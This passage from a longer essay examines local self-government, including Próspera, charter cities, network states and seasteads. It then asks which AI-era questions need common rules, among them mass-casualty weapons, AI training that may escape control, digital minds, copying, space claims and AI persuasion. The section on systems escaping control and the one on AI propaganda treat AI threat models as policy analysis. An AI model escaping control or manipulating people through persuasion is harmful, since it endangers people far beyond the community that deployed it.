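Augsburg also failed because the two sides disagreed about what each already owned and had no judge they both trusted, a problem the rule leaves out. Kansas had a similar problem, since its factions could not agree on who was entitled to vote. The 1624 date did not remove such disputes, but it gave both sides a common starting point for arguing about them.

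Dissenters who live with an arrangement don't necessarily accept it. Under the Ottoman millet system, a Christian who paid the special tax and kept quiet may have accepted the bargain or may have had no means of resisting, and we can't tell which from how long the system lasted.

In the abortion dispute, the two conditions conflict. Abortion pills sent by post make a ban easier to live with for residents who reject it, but each delivery also makes the ban less effective, so the states that passed bans find the shield laws harder to tolerate.

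## What have charter cities, network states and seasteads shown?

Catholics, Lutherans and Dutch Calvinists already had communities when governments left disputed questions to them. Over the past two decades some economists, investors and programmers have worked in the opposite order, planning a new community first, on land, online or at sea, and then looking for a government that will let it make its own rules. Four questions help in judging what these projects show about settling values locally: what each could decide, who could overrule it, who could join or leave, and what became of it.

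### Charter cities and special zones

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land and give it a charter with better rules than its own, and people would move there only if they liked the charter. Because investors would not trust a promise that the next president could break, Romer suggested that a richer country, such as Canada, could guarantee the charter and help run the city. Critics saw this as a return to colonial rule, since residents would answer to officials whom foreign voters had put in power.

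Marc Ravalomanana, the president of Madagascar, was interested in Romer's idea of a charter city. At about the same time, his government was negotiating to lease a huge area of farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo. Anger over the lease contributed to the protests that drove him from office in March 2009, and the charter city plan went no further.

Honduras came closer. Its Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow special development regions, and Romer expected to help oversee them through an independent commission. He withdrew in September 2012, after the government signed an agreement with investors that the commission had not seen. Opponents filed more than fifty constitutional challenges, according to PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on an Italian activist site. The Supreme Court struck the regions down in October,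 and in December Congress dismissed four of the judges who had opposed them. Congress cited a ruling on police reform, but PeaceLink regards the dismissals as a coup by legal means that cleared the way for another attempt. A month later Congress amended the constitution again.

Supporters of charter cities usually point to two successful zones. One is Shenzhen, an area of small towns and villages on the border with Hong Kong when China opened a special economic zone there in 1980. Foreign companies could build factories in the zone, pay lower taxes and hire workers on contract, when the state still assigned most urban jobs in China. In 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a plot of land, although the constitution forbade such sales. The national legislature amended the constitution the next year. Shenzhen now has more than 17 million people, and many of the commercial rules it tried first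 apply across China.

The Communist Party let Shenzhen experiment with little else. Censorship, criminal law and limits on family size applied there as they did in Beijing. For years Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter the zone, and most migrant workers could not get the local registration that gave families full access to schools and health care.

The Dubai International Financial Centre, which opened in 2004, changed private law more thoroughly. The United Arab Emirates amended its constitution so that financial zones could opt out of federal civil and commercial law. The centre then wrote its own statutes and set up English-language common-law courts, where two banks can litigate much as they would in London. Federal criminal law still applies in the centre, so insulting religion there is a crime.

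One of the Dubai centre's services does affect a question of values. Since 2015 non-Muslims have been able to register wills there, which lets them choose their heirs and their children's guardians instead of leaving the decision to courts that might apply Islamic rules. Foreign professionals had long wanted this, and Dubai gave up little by granting it. Muslims cannot use the service, so it does not let anyone opt out of their own community's religious law.

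### How Próspera worked

The second Honduran attempt produced the most ambitious zone so far. The 2013 law created Employment and Economic Development Zones (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Each could set its own regulations and taxes and have its own system for settling disputes. A national committee approved each zone's charter and appointed its highest official, the technical secretary. PeaceLink objects that the executive filled this committee with people Juan Orlando Hernández trusted. Hernández led Congress when it passed the law and was president from 2014 to 2022.

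Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a filing in the case against Honduras, gives the Próspera founders' side. Erick Brimen, an American investment banker born in Venezuela, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, believed that bad government was keeping Latin America poor. They say Honduran officials courted them for months. They formed the company in 2017, set up the zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán and later extended it to the mainland port of La Ceiba. The company raised more than $166 million and recruited former executives of the Dubai centre.

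The company expected to earn money by developing land and charging residents a fee for what it calls "governance-as-a-service". In that respect Próspera resembles Patchwork, although it is inside an existing state. Its rules include a bill of rights, low taxes and a common-law system. A business may choose the regulations of one of several developed countries or propose its own, and it generally needs insurance to cover any harm it causes. By law, 90% of the zone's workers had to be Honduran.

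New residents of Próspera sign an agreement with the zone, so they consent to its rules more explicitly than people do in an ordinary town. They have less of what Hirschman called voice, meaning a say in changing the rules. The company appoints four of the nine council members, and important decisions need six votes, so the company can block any change it dislikes. Exit, Hirschman's term for leaving, is easy because residents don't need anyone's permission and many have a home elsewhere.

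Honduran criminal law still applied in Próspera, as did the parts of the constitution on matters such as defence, elections and passports. Honduras bans abortion completely, so Próspera could not have legalised it even if every resident had wanted to. The zone had unusual freedom over contracts, building codes and company law, but little over the questions that most divide Honduran Catholics, evangelicals and feminists.

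Medicine is the main exception. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, the zone calls itself the world's most flexible jurisdiction for health and biotechnology and claims it can cut research times by up to 70%. The company says that Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who is trying to slow his own ageing, received a gene therapy there. Fernando García Rodríguez, who was the Castro government's commissioner against the ZEDEs, told la diaria that researchers on Roatán were working without any certification. Whether an adult may take an unproven treatment that alters his body is a moral question, close to that of how far people may change themselves. So far the zone has mostly tested the easier case, in which a wealthy adult takes the risk himself, and has not had to decide whether parents may alter a child.

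Estimates of Próspera's size come mostly from the company. On its website, it claims more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries and more than 500 active firms, according to la diaria. People can register as e-residents without moving to Roatán, so the number who live there is probably much smaller. In La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, Brimen put the peak at about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs. He also predicted that the model could raise employment from 500,000 to 5 million jobs in as little as 10 to 20 years. The higher figure is about the size of Honduras's workforce.

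### The neighbours in Crawfish Rock

In 2020, residents of Crawfish Rock, a small village next to the zone, protested that nobody had consulted them properly before Próspera began, although an international convention on indigenous peoples requires it. Many also feared that the state would use its powers under the ZEDE law to take their land for the zone. The company denied wanting this.

Honduras Próspera Inc. describes a very different relationship. It says 40% of the community depends on the zone, and lists running water, English classes, an after-school programme, and transport for pupils who would otherwise walk an hour and a half to school. In its filing, the company quotes grateful workers, one of whom says Próspera "brought equality to us". The company was suing for damages and had an obvious reason to choose such witnesses, but they may still have been sincere.

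Both accounts can be accurate. A villager may welcome a job and still object to having no vote in a neighbouring government that could affect land prices, the water supply and the future of the coast. That objection matters more as more of the village depends on Próspera. Agreements between the company and its residents do not help people who live just outside the boundary.

The same complaint has come up again, this time in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that a company called New Land has promoted a technology park there. Indigenous leaders say nobody consulted them, and they compare the project to the ZEDEs.

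### Repeal, ruling and claim

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the 2013 law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that amendment needed a second vote in a later session, which Congress never completed.

The Supreme Court went further on 20 September 2024, ruling that the zones' whole legal basis had been unconstitutional from the beginning. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges agreed unanimously on unconstitutionality but voted only eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive. The second vote matters to investors because it calls into question the rights they acquired before the ruling. If the law had ended only in 2024, they could have argued that those rights survived.

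Honduras Próspera Inc. says that Castro's government had packed the court, and that earlier judges had upheld the zones three times. Opponents can make a similar complaint about those earlier rulings, which came after Congress had dismissed four judges who rejected the previous scheme. The company also notes that only 3% of Castro's voters named the ZEDEs as a main reason for their choice. That figure shows that the issue decided few votes, not that people liked the zones. The unanimous vote in Congress, which included members of the party that had created the zones, is better evidence that the zones had become hard to defend.

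The company had already taken its case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where foreign investors can bring claims against states. Its central argument is that Honduras promised to leave the rules alone for fifty years, a promise it puts together in several steps:

1. The 2013 law provided that if Congress repealed it, the rights of residents and investors would continue for at least ten years.
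2. Honduras later signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the zones' legal framework for fifty years.
3. The zone law gave everyone operating in a ZEDE the best treatment that Honduras granted under any trade agreement, so the fifty years applied to them as well.
4. A trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic contains a similar promise to American investors.

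If this argument succeeds, a treaty with Kuwait will have bound Honduras to half a century of special rules on Roatán that most Hondurans had no chance to vote on. The company answers that the arrangement is meant to provide long commitments, because nobody builds a port or a city on a promise that lasts only until the next election. Romer wanted a guarantor country to solve this problem, a role that treaties and arbitrators have taken over in Próspera's case.

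The company has reduced its claim, which many reports still put at about $10.8 billion. The Intercept (2024) put it at more than $10 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. In October 2025 the company asked the tribunal either to restore its rights for the whole guaranteed period and compensate it for losses until then, or to award $1.63 billion in damages. It also wants $1 million for moral harm, such as the threats that it says officials made against Brimen. The filing still includes a figure close to the original, $10.6 billion, as the company's estimate of what its business plan would have been worth.

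Under the trade agreement, a tribunal that orders a state to restore property must let the state pay damages instead. The arbitrators can therefore make the repeal expensive, but they cannot force Honduras to keep the zone. The agreement protects foreign investors, so a Honduran worker who lost her job because the zone closed could not bring a claim under it.

### Where Próspera stands in 2026

Castro's government took Honduras out of ICSID in 2024, but this did not end Próspera's case, which had begun earlier. In an open letter quoted by The Intercept, a group of economists praised the withdrawal as a "critical defence of Honduran democracy". The new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026, though ICSID (2026) notes that Honduras still had to ratify it. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that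 indigenous and human rights groups oppose the return because they think the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights.

Honduras had meanwhile asked the tribunal to decide whether it had jurisdiction before considering the substance of the claim. The tribunal refused in March because, according to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), it found the objections too closely tied to the main dispute to decide separately.

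Two years after the Supreme Court's ruling, La Prensa reports that firms are still operating in the zone, though without the legal framework that attracted them. In July 2026 Próspera announced a collaboration with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). But Próspera warns on its website that the ruling increases the risk of expropriation, violence and adverse court decisions.

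The zone also continues to appoint officials. On 15 September 2026 Jorge Colindres, its technical secretary, swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as a "civil prosecutor". El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición* reports that the office representing the Honduran state then filed a criminal complaint against both men for treason and usurping public functions. The office says the new post carries powers to collect taxes by force and protect public order, which the constitution reserves for the state.

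A week later the company proposed talks to establish which rules now apply to its investment and then seek a friendly settlement. The state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, has since told El Heraldo that he is willing to listen but must enforce the ruling. A change of president has therefore made the government more welcoming to investors but has not restored the zone's legal powers.

### Communities that begin online

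Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor, reversed Romer's order in *The Network State*, a book he published in 2022. Romer would start with land and rules and wait for people to come, whereas Srinivasan would start with people who already agree. His steps, slightly condensed, are:

1. Found an online community around a shared purpose.
2. Organise it so that members can act together, for example by bargaining as a group.
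3. Build trust through meetings in person, and an internal economy with a cryptocurrency.
4. Raise money from members to buy houses, and eventually whole towns, in different countries.
5. Link these places through the internet, and publish a census of members, income and property.
6. Persuade at least one existing government to recognise the community as a state.

Values have a larger role in Srinivasan's network states than in most plans for charter cities. He wants each community to start from a moral belief, its "one commandment", on which it thinks the rest of society is wrong. In his imaginary examples, one community bans sugar and another keeps some hours of the day free of the internet. People could live by either rule in shared buildings without a government's consent. A third community would let adults take medicines that American regulators have not approved. Srinivasan accepts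 that it would need a state's consent, because its rule conflicts with public law.

His examples show how much communities can settle by contract. Monasteries and kibbutzim have long lived by demanding rules of their own. The difficulty starts with the last step, recognition, because governments have little reason to grant it to a new state whose members are scattered across other countries and remain citizens there.

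Srinivasan opened the Network School in September 2024 at Forest City, a largely empty development on artificial islands in Malaysia, near Singapore. It began as a three-month trial and then continued. Members apply, pay monthly, and study, exercise and work on start-ups together. They can go home when they like. The school chooses its members, timetable and food, but Malaysia controls visas and criminal law. The school is therefore stronger evidence that people will pay to live among others who share their outlook than it is that such a group can govern itself.

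In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought about 200 people to a resort in Montenegro for a two-month gathering called Zuzalu. He thought it was long enough to become part of people's lives, unlike a conference, and small enough to organise quickly. Participants worked on cryptography, longevity and artificial intelligence, and had a digital pass that proved membership without revealing the holder's name.

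Zuzalu inspired many other temporary settlements. One of them, Vitalia, brought people interested in longevity to Próspera for two months in early 2024, so a community formed around an idea used a zone with unusual laws. Combining the two may be more realistic than Srinivasan's final step, because the community needs only a friendly host, not its own state. But Zuzalu had almost nothing to decide beyond its programme and house rules. The organisers chose whom to invite, everyone knew the closing date, and nobody had to share a school, a court or a budget with people they had come to dislike.

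### Seasteads

Seasteads seem to avoid the need for a host state. Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Friedman hoped people would live on floating platforms that they could tow away if they disliked their community's government. This comes close to meeting Tiebout's assumption of full mobility, because a family could change communities without leaving its house.

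The institute soon found that the open ocean was too expensive and looked for sheltered water, which governments control. It signed a non-binding agreement with French Polynesia in January 2017. Local people objected to a tax haven for rich foreigners, and the government let the agreement lapse.

In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner Supranee Thepdet moved into a small floating cabin off Phuket. A company called Ocean Builders had placed it just outside what the couple understood to be Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived in April and towed the cabin away.

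They had misjudged how far a coastal state's authority reaches. A country's territorial sea normally extends 12 nautical miles, but the law of the sea also gives the country jurisdiction over many structures within 200 nautical miles. Farther out, a ship must be registered in a country and is subject to that country's law. A group could try to go without registration, but then no state would protect it.

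Elwartowski and his partners next bought a cruise ship with 777 cabins, renamed it *Satoshi* after bitcoin's unknown inventor and planned to anchor it off Panama as a floating town. Panama was willing to host them but insisted on regulating the vessel as a ship. The owners could not find an insurer and sold the ship before anyone moved in. Ocean Builders went on to make floating houses for use in Panamanian waters, under Panamanian law.

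### Freedom cities and Praxis

While campaigning for US president in March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on undeveloped federal land. In 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition lobbied for zones where companies could test anti-ageing treatments or build nuclear reactors and housing without the usual federal approvals. Próspera's chief of staff was one of the coalition's representatives.

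The coalition considered several legal routes, including agreements between states, an act of Congress and executive orders. An executive order would be quickest, but the next president could revoke it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, though a later Congress could still repeal it, as the Honduran Congress did with its own law. American investors might then claim compensation in American courts, but they could not rely on an investment treaty against their own government.

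Praxis, a company Dryden Brown co-founded in 2019, has recruited members online for a city it hopes to build. It talks more about restoring Western civilisation than about cutting regulation, so it might have tested more clearly whether a community can form around values. Brown has looked for land around the Mediterranean and went to Greenland to ask about buying territory. In 2024 Praxis announced up to $525 million in financing, most of it conditional on meeting targets. In 2025 it proposed a city near a Space Force base in California, but it had still not governed anyone.

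### What can be inferred

| Project | What it could decide | Who could overrule it | Who could join or leave | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Investment, land use and labour contracts | The central government | Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter | Huge growth, and its commercial rules spread |
| Dubai's financial centre | Most civil and commercial law | Dubai and the federation | Firms with a licence, and their staff | Lasted, and other states copied it |
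| Próspera | Taxes, regulation and private law | The Honduran Congress and Supreme Court | Anyone who signed its agreement, and they could leave freely | Still operates, with its legal basis gone |
| Network School | Its programme and house rules | Malaysia | Paying applicants, who could leave freely | Continued after its first three months |
| Zuzalu | Its programme and house rules | Montenegro | Invited guests, who could leave freely | Ended as planned and inspired others |
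| Thai seastead | Very little in practice | Thailand | Two residents, who fled | The navy removed it within months |

Every project depended on a host state's consent, including the seastead, whose residents believed they needed none. Shenzhen and Dubai's centre lasted because governments wanted what they produced. Próspera lost its legal basis after its political supporters lost power. Unless someone stronger than the host states guaranteed them, an archipelago of such zones would fall short of a meta-utopia, because each zone would depend on its host's continued permission.

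The projects also provide little evidence about deep moral disagreement, because they mostly avoided it. Host governments give up control of company law more readily than control of abortion or how children are raised, and founders who need permission ask for what they can get. The closest cases are Dubai's wills and Próspera's gene therapies, where the host let adults make choices that mainly affected themselves or their own families. None of these cases resembles the congregation that raises its children with AI companions and steers them away from doubt.

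The failures are not evidence that communities with unusual values cannot govern themselves, either. Honduras abolished its zones because of how politicians had created them and what they meant for national sovereignty, before anyone could learn how Próspera would treat a second generation of residents. Storms, sewage and insurance are obstacles to seasteads, but they have nothing to do with values. Most members of Zuzalu and the Network School were mobile adults with savings and another country to return to, so the ease with which people left doesn't show that exit works in general.

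Defenders reply that larger rights begin with small trials. A founder who demanded full self-government on the first day would get nothing, so it makes sense to ask for a commercial court or a medical exemption, show that no disaster follows, and then ask for more. Shenzhen, for example, auctioned land before China changed its constitution. After Dubai opened a financial centre with its own common-law courts, Abu Dhabi and Kazakhstan opened similar ones. Religious freedom in the Holy Roman Empire also grew from limited concessions, such as permission to worship at home.

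The reply is persuasive about commercial law, where a host country can copy a successful rule and take credit for it, but less so about values that most people in the host country reject. German princes let religious dissenters worship at home after thirty years of war had shown that they could not suppress the other faith, and the dissenters had princes of their own religion to negotiate for them. Próspera has a trade agreement, a pending claim for $1.63 billion and some grateful employees, but there have never been many Honduran voters who would object to losing it.

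## Which AI-era value questions cannot be settled locally?

Governments have let new communities experiment with company law but have mostly kept the harder moral questions for themselves. If communities decided those questions, some of their decisions would affect people who had no part in making them. The case for local choice depends on four assumptions: a decision mainly affects the people who make it, those people can leave, the community can drop a decision that turns out badly, and it is deciding about something of its own. A question cannot be settled locally if any of these assumptions fails, so each one serves as a test.

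### Four tests

The outsider test applies when a choice seriously harms people outside the community who did not agree to it. The test needs a threshold because almost every choice has some effect on outsiders. A town that bans AI companions costs their makers a few sales, but that harm is too small to justify intervention by a world authority. The test also has to count risks. A 1% chance of killing a million outsiders is a serious harm, even though the deaths will probably never happen.

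The exit test applies when a choice binds beings who cannot leave. In an archipelago, staying without complaint is some evidence that a member accepts the rules, but only if she is able to leave and was not built to want nothing else. Human children are the familiar example of beings who cannot leave, but digital minds could come to outnumber them.

A choice meets the irreversibility test when nobody anywhere could undo a mistake. Nozick and Alexander both wanted communities to experiment, which is useful only if somebody is left to learn from the failures. A community's decision to cut down its only forest does not meet the test, since other communities can see the result and keep theirs. A choice can meet the test without harming anyone alive now, because one generation may happily agree to something that its successors cannot change.

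The shared-claim test applies when a choice divides something everyone has a claim to. If a company takes an unowned asteroid, one fewer is left for everyone else. The outsider test may still show no harm, because nobody is worse off than the day before.

When a question meets a test, communities need a common rule for part of it, and they may still disagree about what that rule should be. The rest of the question need not move to the global layer.

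### Weapons and attacks on infrastructure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. Nobody knew in advance that a nuclear bomb would need several kilograms of material that is hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

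Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. An archipelago with a very thin global layer would have all three features, including the variety of motives by design.

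Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Sorting people into peaceful communities would not protect them from a pathogen released elsewhere. Even halving the number of people willing to use such weapons might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, since many possible weapons would need only a handful of users to cause mass destruction.

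Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the controls needed to prevent it. He compares a state that refused these controls for the sake of its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors and officers check. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A community founded on privacy would have to give up its purpose to accept the tags.

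Bostrom does not recommend the tags. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live, which are the experiments an archipelago is meant to protect. His argument supports only a power to suppress acts that a very large majority already strongly condemns, though a global layer with that power could still watch everyone closely while forbidding very little.

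AI controls could start with suppliers instead of individuals. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could provide synthetic DNA, so that people would not own the machines that make it. Communities could similarly agree to require developers to restrict models with dangerous biological abilities to vetted laboratories. This works as long as few organisations can build or run such models. Once copies circulate, nobody can recall them all, so releasing a model may meet both the irreversibility test and the outsider test.

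Attacks on infrastructure are usually a weaker case for common control. A model that helps someone shut down a neighbouring town's power grid harms outsiders, but engineers can normally restore the grid, and the same model might have helped them find the weakness first. Bostrom's hypothesis would cover such attacks if they became so easy that a great many happened at once. Below that level, shared security standards and a duty to compensate victims might be enough. Communities could hardly manage without any common rules, because an AI agent can enter another organisation's computers without any person crossing a border, and the victim may not know which community's law applies.

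### Training systems that may escape control

A community that trains an AI system it may be unable to control puts everyone at risk, including people outside the community. Bostrom describes two precedents from nuclear testing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in calculating the bomb's yield rather than in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite.

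A community may decide to take such a risk even if it reasons carefully about its own interests. Suppose there are 100 equal communities, and one of them would gain 10 from training a powerful system. There is a 1% chance that the system escapes control and every community loses 500. The community's expected loss is 5, which is less than its gain of 10, so it goes ahead. The other 99 communities together expect to lose 495 and gain nothing.

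A common rule could prevent this by making the community take other communities' losses into account. But it doesn't help if everyone misjudges the danger. Bostrom separates disasters caused by bad incentives from those in which even well-coordinated actors would go ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms. If the global layer approved one training method for all communities based on a mistaken calculation, it would expose them all at once. It would be safer to set a minimum standard of proof globally and let individual communities demand more.

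### Minds that cannot leave

Digital minds would fit badly into a system that relies on the right to leave. If a digital mind sent a copy of itself to another community, the original would stay behind, so a right of exit would have to include releasing the original and providing somewhere for it to run. A digital mind's owner could also stop it from asking to leave by switching it off.

Liberal pluralists already worry that people could design minds never to want to leave, and copying makes this much easier. Suppose a company creates a thousand different minds for tedious work and asks each whether it wants to leave. It then deletes the 999 that say yes and makes a million copies of the one that says no. All one million workers are there willingly. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that consent cannot reliably protect even AIs as capable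 as a human adult in such cases, because someone could copy an unusually compliant mind to create an enormous exploited underclass.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A global layer that enforced this would need to judge how well the mind's life was going, because asking whether it wanted to leave would not be enough. That judgment would require some theory of what makes a life go well for a being unlike any human.

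It would also need to look inside private computers, since an owner could imprison or mistreat a mind there without anyone else knowing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. If its code were public, communities could check what it was able to report. Such an inspector would reveal much less about innocent people than human inspectors would, but someone would still have to decide what counted as a crime.

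If each community decided for itself whether to protect AIs, those that did would be at a disadvantage. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers giving AIs rights to good treatment and to payment for their work. He thinks such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would put the countries that followed them at a disadvantage. He also expects companies to train AIs not to argue for their own rights, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the AIs were content. If governments used advanced AI to keep enforcing early laws about digital minds, a local mistake could last a very long time.

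### Copies, votes and shared funds

Suppose 100 communities of a million members each elect a common assembly by population. One community creates 100 million digital minds and counts them as members. It now has 101 million of the federation's 200 million members, a majority, without anyone having voted twice. If the federation also pays every member an equal income from a fixed fund, everyone else's payment falls by half, although nothing has been stolen.

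Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that ordinary principles of equality would produce this result without malice. If digital minds had as strong a claim to a basic income as humans do, they could quickly become so numerous that an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Distributing the money by how much good it does would hardly help humans, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

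Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. Anyone who creates new minds might also have to post a bond to cover those minds' needs, or get a permit under a quota. To check whether such rules are fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could duplicate themselves as easily as digital minds can. Human societies would surely stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones, so a similar limit on digital minds need not be prejudice against machines.

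Each remedy has a drawback in an archipelago. Giving every community one vote would remove the incentive to make copies but reward communities for splitting in two. Fixing each community's weight at its population on a set date would remove both incentives, much as the 1624 rule limited quarrels over church property. But it would deny influence to minds created later, even if they were fully entitled to it. Communities could keep control of their own elections, because the other towns lose nothing if copies can vote for one town's council without increasing that town's weight in the federation.

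### Claims on space

MacAskill fears that the first to take resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Even within the solar system, this could let a small group become more powerful than everyone else combined if it captured enough of the Sun's energy, which is roughly a billion times what reaches the Earth. Almost all other usable resources are around other stars. First-come ownership therefore meets the shared-claim test, and it may meet the irreversibility test if nobody can later dislodge the owners.

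International law only partly answers the question. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opens space to all states and, according to the legal training notes *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, rules out national claims of sovereignty. States still disagree about whether a company may own the minerals it extracts, which American law has allowed since 2015. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call the treaty "deeply aspirational" but weak. They focus on military uses of space, but the same weakness would probably make the treaty ineffective against well-armed prospectors.

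An obvious alternative would be to give everyone an equal share of space. MacAskill asks whether "everyone" would include future generations and digital people, and what should happen to the shares of people who don't want to own a distant star. If digital people counted, anyone could claim more space by making more of them, so communities would have to agree on rules for copying them before dividing space by population. They would probably have little time to do this. MacAskill guesses that large-scale settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is coming.

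### Persuasion across borders

Persuasion is the hardest of these cases to classify. If the congregation's AI companions convert half the town, the remaining residents may say that a neighbour has attacked their way of life, while the converts may say that they have learned the truth. Whether the outsider test applies depends on whether conversion harmed the converts, and the two sides disagree about that because they disagree about the faith.

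Bostrom and Shulman think that important social values may be vulnerable to AI propaganda, and that societies may need to act deliberately to preserve conditions for reflection. One reason is scale, since a missionary can talk to only a few people a day, whereas a community with enough computing power could assign every adult in a neighboring community a patient AI companion that remembers every conversation. A town could block such companions, but the same filter could also keep residents from learning about better places to live.

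A common rule could regulate how AIs persuade people without restricting the views they promote. It might require an AI to disclose that it is an AI and whom it works for, and forbid it to pose as a friend or relative. Communities that agree on little else could accept this, since any of them could be targeted. The rule would not stop an honest AI that is very good at persuading people. Any further limit would have to distinguish fair from unfair persuasion, and a town council and a missionary would probably disagree about the difference.

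| Case | Does it harm outsiders? | Does it bind beings who cannot leave? | Could it be irreversible for everyone? | Does it divide what all claim? | What stays local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Yes | No | Yes | No | Uses of models without the dangerous abilities |
| Help with attacks on infrastructure | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Security above a common minimum |
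| Training that may escape control | Yes, as a risk | Yes, if there is nowhere safe to go | Yes | No | Stricter standards, and uses of approved systems |
| Digital minds that may suffer | Only if moral concern counts | Yes | Possibly, if early laws last | No | Their work and status, above a minimum of good treatment |
| Rapid copying of minds | Yes, if power follows numbers | Often, the copies | Possibly, if a new majority rewrites the rules | Yes | Votes in the community's own elections |
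| Claims on space | Possibly, through the owner's power | Possibly, later generations | Yes | Yes | How to live on an agreed holding |
| Persuasion across borders | Disputed | Sometimes | Rarely | No | What to teach and, within limits, what to let in |

### Moral concern at a distance

In the table, suffering inside a closed community is a harm to outsiders only if their moral concern counts. Many people care about strangers and would pay to stop cruelty they will never see. For them, a cruel practice in one community makes the world worse, wherever they live.

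Suppose one community keeps digital minds in misery for entertainment, and 100 other communities want this to end. Each of the 100 would give up as much as 3 units of wealth to end it, and the first community would stop if it received 100 units. If each of the others paid 1 unit, the practice would stop and each would be better off by 2 units.

None of the 100 will pay the whole cost alone, because it would be spending 100 on something it values at 3. Each also does better by letting the others pay, since it then gets the full 3 for free. If they all wait for one another, the minds go on suffering, even though every community, including the one that keeps them, would have preferred the deal.

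A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not it benefits them personally, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. As with other public goods, people who don't contribute still get what they wanted. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, argues that this problem could matter greatly for the long-term future.

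In one of the paper's examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. After meeting basic needs, each can buy simulations of himself, which only he values, or fund a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each values a dollar spent on his own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the common good. If they decide separately, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the common good. If they can bind one another to contribute, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the common good, because everyone else gives a dollar too. They then spend $99 trillion on it and $1 trillion on basic needs. A single ruler who owned everything would spend nothing on the common good, because nobody else could match his contribution.

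Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed but governance should not be highly fragmented. A world of millions of independent communities, with nobody able to make them contribute, would have many potential contributors but no reliable way to bring them together. Forethought tentatively prefers one government, or a fairly small number, with the power to tax people for goods they vote for.

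Its case against relying on contracts is particularly relevant to an archipelago. The 100 communities could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all of them join. But if each has an independent 99% chance of signing, the chance that all 100 will sign is only about 37%. They could instead require 90 signatures, with each signatory paying 1.11. Each community would then hope to be one of the ten that pay nothing. Signing is in its interest only if the chance that its signature is decisive is more than about three-fifths of the chance that enough others will sign anyway. Forethought also raises a stranger problem. People might alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

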